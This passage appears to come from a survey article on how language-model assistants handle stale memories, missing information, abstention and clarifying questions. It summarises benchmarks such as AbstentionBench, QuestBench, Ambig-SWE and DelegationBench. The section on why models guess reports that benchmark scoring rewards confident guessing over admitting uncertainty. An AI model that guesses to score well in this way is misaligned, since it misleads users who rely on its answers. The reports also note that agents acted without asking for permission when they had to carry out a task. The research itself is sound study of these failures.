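An assistant's memory also contains conclusions that it drew from earlier facts. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the links between those facts and conclusions. Suppose one note records that a hotel has rooms free on January 10, a second concludes that the hotel suits the user's trip, and a third records a decision to book it. If the hotel then sells out, PACMI marks the first note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as useful only as history. A note about the hotel's breakfast stays active because it doesn't depend on the vacancy, even though its wording may be very similar. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed.

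Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with one question about the present, one about the past and one based on an outdated premise. PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best of five other methods. The whole difference came from the questions with an outdated premise, where PACMI scored 97% and the other method 71%. A method that rewrote old notes in place got only 42% of the questions about the past right, because it had erased the earlier values. PACMI keeps those values and changes only their status.

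The experiment is weak evidence for tracing links, the new part of the method. Without tracing, PACMI made 11 mistakes instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the separate step that checks a question for outdated premises, it got 50 of the 100 presupposing questions wrong instead of 3. Each case had only six old notes, so the language model usually saw the new fact even without tracing. The researchers also supplied the links between notes by hand. An assistant with thousands of notes would have to build them from ordinary text, which the researchers describe as an unsolved problem.

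### Have newer models closed the gap?

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 STALE scenarios, and it scored 39.5%. This isn't directly comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%, because Sonnet received a short selection of passages instead of the whole history. In 42% of the scenarios, the selection left out the old remark, the new one, or both. Some of the failures therefore came from retrieval, and better reasoning by Sonnet could not have fixed them.

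Sun and He then added a check on Sonnet's draft answers. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas, a draft might suggest places around Seattle without stating that the user lives there. Using GPT-5.5 to examine only what the drafts assumed exposed the outdated fact in 38% of open requests, compared with 88% of direct questions and all the presupposing ones. Sun and He's system therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life and compares the draft with each change. This raised the score to 73.6%, with large gains on open requests.

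The check also rewrote 80% of the answers in a separate set of conversations where nothing had changed, mostly by adding an unnecessary question to the user. A version that rewrote an answer only when it found an outdated fact changed 3% of them and still scored 72.3% on STALE. The second version is probably better for everyday use, because repeated questions about, for example, whether they have moved house would soon annoy people.

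Results vary greatly between models. Xiong and colleagues adapted the knock-on scenarios to an AI agent that rejoins a team after an absence. Before the agent resumes work, a method called TRACE checks the agent's old memories against what happened while it was away. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70% with the best of the simpler methods and 89% with TRACE. Qwen3.5-122B rose from 30% to 52%, and DeepSeek v4 Flash from 27% to 54%.

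Long histories with many changes are harder. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes a benchmark in which a typical question about three months of conversations draws on 28 of them and involves about 15 updates or deletions. Answers lose points for using expired information. In a trial with one simulated user, Claude Fable 5 scored between 22 and 25 out of 100 on remembering facts over three months, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same. The models did much better at recommendations, where an approximate picture of the user is often enough.

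*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on memories that conflict in ways the record can't settle. All five were still better at describing the conflict than at dealing with it, and they often failed to ask the question whose answer would have changed their recommendation.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of December 2026, and there is little reason to think that the low scores reflect a fixed limit of language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out about a month apart, and one scored more than three times as high as the other on the same histories.

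### When no trace of the change arrives

Every repair described so far needs an outcome, a document or a remark that the change has affected. Hu and Ramachandran also tested models without such evidence, asking them to book the user's usual airline when the only information in the prompt was an old note that named the wrong company. The models booked the outdated airline 92 to 100% of the time, and the larger ones did so slightly more often than the smallest. A model has no way to distinguish a user who has changed airlines without mentioning it from one who hasn't, just as the lender's good and bad years look the same until borrowers start to default.

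A model can still estimate how likely an old fact is to hold. If one traveller in ten changes their usual airline each year, a five-year-old note has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of being right, so an assistant that can see the note's date has good reason to ask before buying a ticket. But this estimate is the same for every traveller with a note that old, so the assistant can't tell which of them have switched until one mentions it or a recent booking shows it.

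## Do language models notice that information they need is missing?

Some gaps are visible in the question itself, unlike a traveller's unmentioned change of airline. Suppose Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. How many slices are left? The answer is 3 if the pizza had 12 slices and 8 if it had 24, but the question doesn't include that number. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They call a question answerable only if the information given supports exactly one answer, much as a quantity is identified only if its identification region contains a single value.

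To handle Jenny's question well, a model has to detect that the number of slices is missing, state this in its output, and not give a definite answer. A model can do some of these without the others. It may detect that the number is missing and still answer "3". It may write "assuming 12 slices, 3 are left", which discloses the gap but still gives a figure. A model that refuses every question gives no answer, but it does so without detecting that the number is missing.

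### Finding what was cut from a text

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested only whether models could detect missing text. They gave models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this almost perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 69.6. Both scored above 95 on the numbers, but no model scored above 40 on the code.

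The models found added lines much more easily than removed ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find removed lines.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism most language models use to relate one part of a text to another. The model gives each piece of text a "key", which is a list of numbers. To process a word, it compares a "query" for that word with the keys of the text so far and draws most heavily on the text whose keys match best. A query can find an inserted line about Hogwarts because that line has keys, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy for a query to match.

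The researchers tested this explanation by putting a marker in the copy wherever they had removed a line. Scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where. Attention can't be an absolute barrier to noticing a deletion, since the deleted line still has keys in the original text, and a model can look for each line of the original in the copy. Some models may have done something like this when they reasoned at length before answering, but the extra reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 more tokens per text.

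These scores describe models from 2025, and the same models still top the public leaderboard for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*). Later studies of related tasks suggest that omissions remained difficult to detect. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to check lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion weights recovered them only 10 to 15% of the time, although they proposed about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. The stronger GPT-5.1 appeared to detect more omissions, but the study attributes this to a greater willingness to add answers rather than a better ability to find the missing ones.

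*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that review clinical notes. A panel confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses that reviewers had reported, but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. Markers can't help here, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing. A checklist can help because it replaces an open search with specific questions, such as whether the note records the patient's allergies. As with the lender's files, somebody first has to decide what a complete record should contain.

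### Questions that call for abstention

Users rarely give a model the complete original to compare against. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions lacked a necessary detail or were unclear. Others rested on a false premise, depended on recent events or personal opinion, or had no known answer. In one, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

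The benchmark mainly measures how often models abstain on such questions. A reply counts as abstaining if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question, so the measure doesn't fully distinguish disclosing a gap from withholding an answer. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to near zero on medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights abstained about equally often.

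Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. This training rewards a model for working through problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reaching the right answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail, even after expressing doubt while reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally reduced abstention further.

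Later work found the same pattern in a larger sample than the two models from early 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining.

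#### Puzzles with a clue removed

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested three stronger models on 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. The researchers removed from each puzzle the example whose loss would affect the most questions. In 46 puzzles, this was the only example containing a word needed to answer at least one question. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contained *hoti* ("is").

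The models were told to answer "N/A" when a question couldn't be answered from the examples. In a separate test, each model received the original puzzle, its answers and the damaged version, and judged whether the answers could still be worked out.

| Model | Damaged puzzles judged unsolvable, of 46 | Puzzles declined after the deletion but not before, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 2 |
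| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 0 |

The models were much better at recognising damage when asked about it directly than at declining to answer. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the judging task supplied the intact puzzle, which made the damage easier to find. The right-hand column also counts whole puzzles, even though most questions in a damaged puzzle could still be answered.

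Answering wasn't always a mistake either. A solver might reconstruct a missing word from related forms, and the models may have seen some of these published puzzles in training. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion, although it had judged that version unsolvable. Claude, the most cautious of the three models, declined 11 puzzles after the targeted deletions and 10 after random ones, many of which did no damage. Even Claude, then, didn't reliably abstain when information it needed was missing.

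### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can check whether the working mentions a gap. Gu and colleagues used another language model to judge from the working whether a model recognised that information was missing, and from the final answer whether it abstained. People who checked a sample agreed with these judgements about 96% of the time.

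In Gu and colleagues' first comparison, models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Gu and colleagues describe these as frontier models, but the lowest figure matches that of a fairly small open model, the 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers studied this model and Qwen3-30B more closely. The table gives percentages of the questions with missing information.

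| Model and treatment | Detected the gap | Abstained | Abstained after detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek, told to check for gaps | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek, plain further training | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen, unchanged | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen, told to check for gaps | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |
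| Qwen, plain further training | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 |

The unchanged models noticed about half the gaps but still answered in most of those cases. Plain further training, which rewarded them for abstaining when information was missing and for answering correctly when it wasn't, narrowed the difference between how often they noticed gaps and how often they abstained, but didn't eliminate it. (The paper's text gives Qwen's detection rate after this training as 77.8%, which would leave a wider difference than the table shows.) Simply telling the models to check for missing information worked about as well, so much of the original problem was a habit of answering rather than an inability to recognise gaps.

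Judge-Then-Solve, the researchers' own method, trains a model to state whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. This nearly eliminated cases where the model noticed a gap and answered anyway. Qwen still failed to notice 27% of the gaps, so detection became its main weakness. The method also made the models too cautious on some ordinary questions. DeepSeek's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, and Qwen's from 97.5% to 93.4%.

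#### Signals inside the model

A model may also detect that information is missing without saying so. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five open models to tell answerable mathematics problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the models' reasoning, most classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models recognise unanswerable questions but lack the confidence to abstain.

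The classifiers show that the information is present, but not that a model can use it. They learned from 2,000 labelled pairs of problems and could have relied on signs of artificial editing that play no part in the model's own decision. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that models can use the information. It examined cases in which models had repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning in these cases and asked for an immediate answer, the model abstained at some point in more than half of them.

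Asking a model to name the missing fact can help show whether anything is actually missing. In Jain and Garimella's *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a small model makes five attempts to name what a passage lacks. The program picks the most typical attempt, and a stronger model checks whether the passage lacks that information. This method judged whether passages contained enough information more accurately than two simpler methods on nine of 11 datasets. It did much worse on the other two, scoring 57.6% on one of them, compared with 78.1% for the better of the simpler methods.

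### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models typically needed at most about a quarter of their working to identify missing information. They then kept going, often trying again to solve the problem. The researchers therefore designed a reward that penalises reasoning after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to mention the missing information. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences in total, it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12, it earns about 0.92. A model could earn more by delaying its first mention of the gap, but the researchers found no sign that models did this.

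They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The models abstained more often on questions that called for it, by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the results section but 14.7% according to the paper's summary. Their reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A cruder penalty on all long reasoning cut that accuracy by about 9 points.

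However, shorter reasoning may not explain the improvement in abstention. Rewarding only correct answers and proper abstentions also improved abstention, but shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions only slightly, from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. The new reward's clearest advantage is that it reduces computing time with little loss of accuracy.

The same study compared the models with 83 people. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised both kinds more often than chance. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the people. But the people had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which directed their attention to possible gaps. The models were not offered this choice, although they were told that information might be missing.

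### Confidence when part of the evidence is present

Partial evidence can be more misleading than none, because a model may treat each relevant fact as progress towards an answer. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested this in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* with questions that require three facts in sequence. One question is who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. Answering it requires knowing that the religion is Islam, that the first convert was Ali, and that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. The first two facts are relevant but don't give the answer without the third.

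The researchers measured a model's confidence before it answered by offering it a choice between answering now and seeking more information, and reading the probability it gave to answering. They measured success as the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. On questions of this type, a model with the first two facts had an average confidence of 0.71 but a success rate of 0.06.

SuffiCE, the proposed fix, shows a model the same question with different combinations of evidence and trains its confidence to match its success rate with each combination. One medical case involved a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. On this case, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence fell to 0.16 when it was given the first two facts.

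| Evidence shown | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The X-ray shows a blockage but not its cause, which the biopsy identifies. Before training, the model was almost certain it could answer from the history alone. Training it only on complete cases worked less well, because it learned which cases are hard but had no examples of what happens when evidence is missing.

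Not every model was overconfident. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three datasets, but the larger Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. Lowering every model's confidence by a fixed amount would make the underconfident ones worse. Users also can't assume that a larger model will answer too readily when it has too little evidence.

### Why models guess

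Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to produce text like its training text. It can learn the pattern for spelling regular plurals and apply it to a word it has rarely seen. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but the model has learned from many examples that a date usually follows a question about a birthday.

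We can estimate how many facts are missing from a sample of text by counting those that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear just once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will probably be new. Kalai and colleagues use this principle to show that a model that has completed only this first stage of training should then be wrong about at least roughly a fifth of birthdays. A model can still avoid false answers by learning to reply "I don't know".

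The second stage, in which developers refine and test the model, often discourages it from saying "I don't know". Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday therefore scores higher on average (1/365 of a point) than abstaining.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

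| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains | Guessing pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 25% |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| 3 | −20 | 60 | 75% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that guesses scores higher even though it gives 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in their instructions, so that a model can decide whether it is confident enough to answer. The right penalty depends on the use, and should be higher for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can kill, than for a pub quiz.

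This arithmetic may also explain why reasoning training reduced abstention in AbstentionBench. If every training problem has an answer and only correct answers are rewarded, a model gains nothing by abstaining. Even the plain training by Gu and colleagues, which did reward abstention, favoured answering in doubtful cases. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or a proper abstention, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. If a model would solve 90% of the answerable questions, abstaining earns more on average only when the chance that the question is unanswerable is above about 66%. A model that was 60% sure that information was missing would therefore do better to answer, so this training may be partly why models still detected missing information more often than they abstained.

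### How much leading models differ

Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in late 2026 suggest that models of similar ability guess at very different rates, as they might if guessing depends heavily on what developers reward. The firm's AA-Omniscience benchmark uses factual questions to measure a model's "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 200 has a rate of 200/400, or 50%.

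| Model | Guessed when it did not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first figure comes from the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering.

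A low rate doesn't make a model reliable, because one that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions the model got right. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half the rest, while another answers 100 correctly and guesses wrong on 20% of the rest. The first gives 100 wrong answers and the second gives 180, despite its lower rate.

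Even so, the spread shows that a leading model doesn't have to guess on half the questions it can't answer. The spread and the large effects of instructions and further training in the experiments above suggest that abstention depends heavily on developers' choices. But the spread can't show how much of the difference comes from training, because the models also differ in what they know and ran at different effort settings. Those settings may matter, since longer reasoning generally reduced abstention in AbstentionBench. The test also covers only facts that a model must recall. Models in AbstentionBench could do almost perfectly on one kind of unanswerable question and fail almost completely on another, so a model that declines to guess an obscure date may still assume that Jenny's pizza had 12 slices.

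## When a request is ambiguous, should a model ask or guess?

A person who sends an ambiguous request usually knows what they meant and can often supply the missing information. When the loan officer types "Does the partner earn enough?", the applicant's file won't show whether the officer means the spouse or the business partner, but the officer can say which. The tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) depend on facts of this kind, which only the user knows and which appear in neither the request nor the records. Asking can therefore work better than declining to answer, but every question takes some of the user's time.

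### When is a question worth asking?

A model should ask when the expected loss that an answer would prevent is greater than the loss from asking. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the officer means the spouse and a 20% chance that the officer means the business partner, and that replying to a question takes the officer 2 minutes. If the chatbot guesses "spouse" and drafts a full report on the wrong person, the officer loses 50 minutes. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 50, or 10 minutes, so the chatbot should ask. If the officer only wants a quick figure, a wrong guess might waste 5 minutes. The expected loss is then 1 minute, so the chatbot should guess.

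The chatbot is 80% sure in both cases, so a rule that depends only on its confidence would get one of them wrong. With 50 minutes at stake, it should ask unless it is more than 96% sure. With 5 minutes at stake, that threshold falls to 60%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed confidence thresholds for ignoring the stakes. Its method estimates how much a question would improve the outcome and weighs this against the effort the question demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

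Asking a question doesn't help if every possible answer leads to the same action. If the spouse and the business partner both earn plenty, the chatbot can answer "yes" without knowing which one the officer meant. *From Questions to Decisions* sets its tasks as optimisation problems so that a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. The rule also has to allow for unhelpful replies. If there is an even chance that the officer doesn't know either, the question saves 5 minutes on average instead of 10, which is still more than the time it takes to ask.

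### Picking the one question that matters

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can find the right question when a problem lacks exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to work out how many she has now. The model has to choose a question from a list. The right one is how many eggs Janet had at first. Asking how many she ate would be useless because the problem already includes that number.

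The best models of 2024 and early 2025 chose the right question more than 90% of the time on school mathematics, but at most 50% of the time on logic puzzles and on planning problems about stacking blocks. A typical logic puzzle involved 38 possible facts, compared with three or four in the mathematics problems. A simple search program that explored up to ten steps found the right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems.

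The researchers conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to know what to ask. When they kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, the models' scores hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because a model could pass the solving check by guessing. Each answer was true or false, and a model needed only one right answer even if the puzzle had several completed versions. Even Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on about 95% of the puzzles. The planning problems are a better test, since a lucky guess is unlikely to produce a working plan. Keeping only the planning problems that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve raised its score only from 47% to 54%, so most of its wrong choices did not come from an inability to solve the problem.

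### Coding agents and vague requests

Before a model can ask a question, it has to notice that it needs to. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite each of 500 real reports of software problems as a vague summary that left out important details. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered questions using the full report.

The agents almost never asked questions without instructions to do so. The researchers then gave them both vague and complete reports, with instructions that mildly or strongly encouraged questions. An ideal agent would score 0% in every column of this table.

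| Model | Vague reports with no question, mild | Vague reports with no question, strong | Complete reports with a question, mild | Complete reports with a question, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
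| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of report apart. It made Llama 3.1 ask about nearly everything, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

In a separate experiment, the researchers required every agent to ask. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. The figure was up to 80% for the two older Claude models, 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. Some of these successes may not have depended on the answers, because the agents could solve some problems from the vague summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, made up for missing details by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions.

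#### Agents in late 2026

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

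The researchers also ran two of the weaker models without a client and with the complete requirements.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Request and answers from the client | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The very low scores without a client probably exaggerate how badly the agents guessed, because the tests required particular commands and input formats, and useful software could fail for expecting a different format. The agents' instructions told them to ask about such details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

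*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on everyday tasks such as sending messages and deleting files. The models first judged whether an agent should take a proposed action, ask the user or refuse, and then received the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The tasks didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, so the drop may partly reflect the change of format. Even so, a model's judgements about when an agent should ask are a poor guide to how often it will ask.

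### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often add details to a vague request over several messages, whether or not the model asks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will calculate 60/20, or 3 hours. The correct answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

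Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, scores were 95% of the original level, so the rewording had done little harm. The models often assumed the missing details, gave a complete answer too soon, and relied on that answer even after new information contradicted it. The best attempts at each instruction scored only 16% lower, but the difference between good and bad attempts more than doubled.

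On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received the full instruction at once and 59% when the instruction arrived in pieces. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised the lower score to 77%. The same pieces in a new conversation gave 91%, which suggests that the model's earlier wrong answers had kept the score down in the original conversation. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to collect their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

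These models are old, but the problem persists in some newer ones. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 in conversations where the user also changed their mind. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with when the models received a single complete request. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that retrieve documents, found at least one model that kept nearly all its accuracy when it was given the question in pieces.

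### Chatbots and medical advice

Someone with a worrying symptom may not know which details matter, so a chatbot can't rely on them to mention everything. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of people who fall ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

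Each participant received up to two of the cases. For each case, they had to choose one of five responses and name the conditions behind that choice. Three groups consulted a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group, and also gave the models the full case descriptions directly.

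| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

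#### How much came from details users left out?

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and in the other nine they never did.

The table gives a rough upper limit on the effect of missing details. The model named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description, but in only about 69% in conversation, a loss of 26 points. Participants named one in their final answers in less than 34.5% of cases, a further loss of at least 34 points. Details that users left out can explain the first loss but not much of the second, because the chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition by then. By this estimate, omissions account for less than half the total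 difference, and probably for less than 26 points, because the models also misread some messages. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The split is approximate, since a model given an incomplete description may also have mentioned the right condition less prominently. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. One correct condition was enough for a list to be scored as correct, which favoured longer lists and may have widened the difference between people and models.

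More questions from the chatbot would therefore solve only part of the problem. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and a chatbot could do the same. It would also have to explain which of its suggestions fits best and how urgent the case is. The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Higher scores on tests that supply a complete description of the case wouldn't show whether they do.

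The trial also gives reason to be cautious about the coding and conversation experiments, which all used simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also found different cases hard. A simulated client who knows every requirement and answers promptly may likewise make asking look more effective than it would be with a busy customer.

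### Annoyance, delay and stated assumptions

Frequent questions annoy people and hold up work, and the decision to ask has to account for this. If the loan officer has to leave a meeting to reply, the question might take 15 minutes instead of 2. That is more than the 10 minutes it saves, so the chatbot should guess. A user who gets many pointless questions may also start to answer them carelessly.

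Better questions can reduce this burden. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Deepseek-v2 often asked for technical details that the user didn't know. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a way to filter out unnecessary questions by writing programs that assume different answers and dropping the question if the programs behave the same way.

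Figures on how often agents ask for clarification in practice are hard to interpret. The software company Cosmic cites Anthropic figures according to which the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. Cosmic takes this as a sign that the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but the figures don't measure how many of the questions were necessary or how often the agent guessed wrongly without anyone noticing.

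The timing of a question matters too, and an agent that is unsure of the goal should ask before it starts. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at different points in long tasks. Agents that learned the goal at the start succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 78% of tasks, but learning it after the first 10% of the work brought almost no benefit. Information about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. After that, clarification of any kind left agents worse off than if they had never asked.

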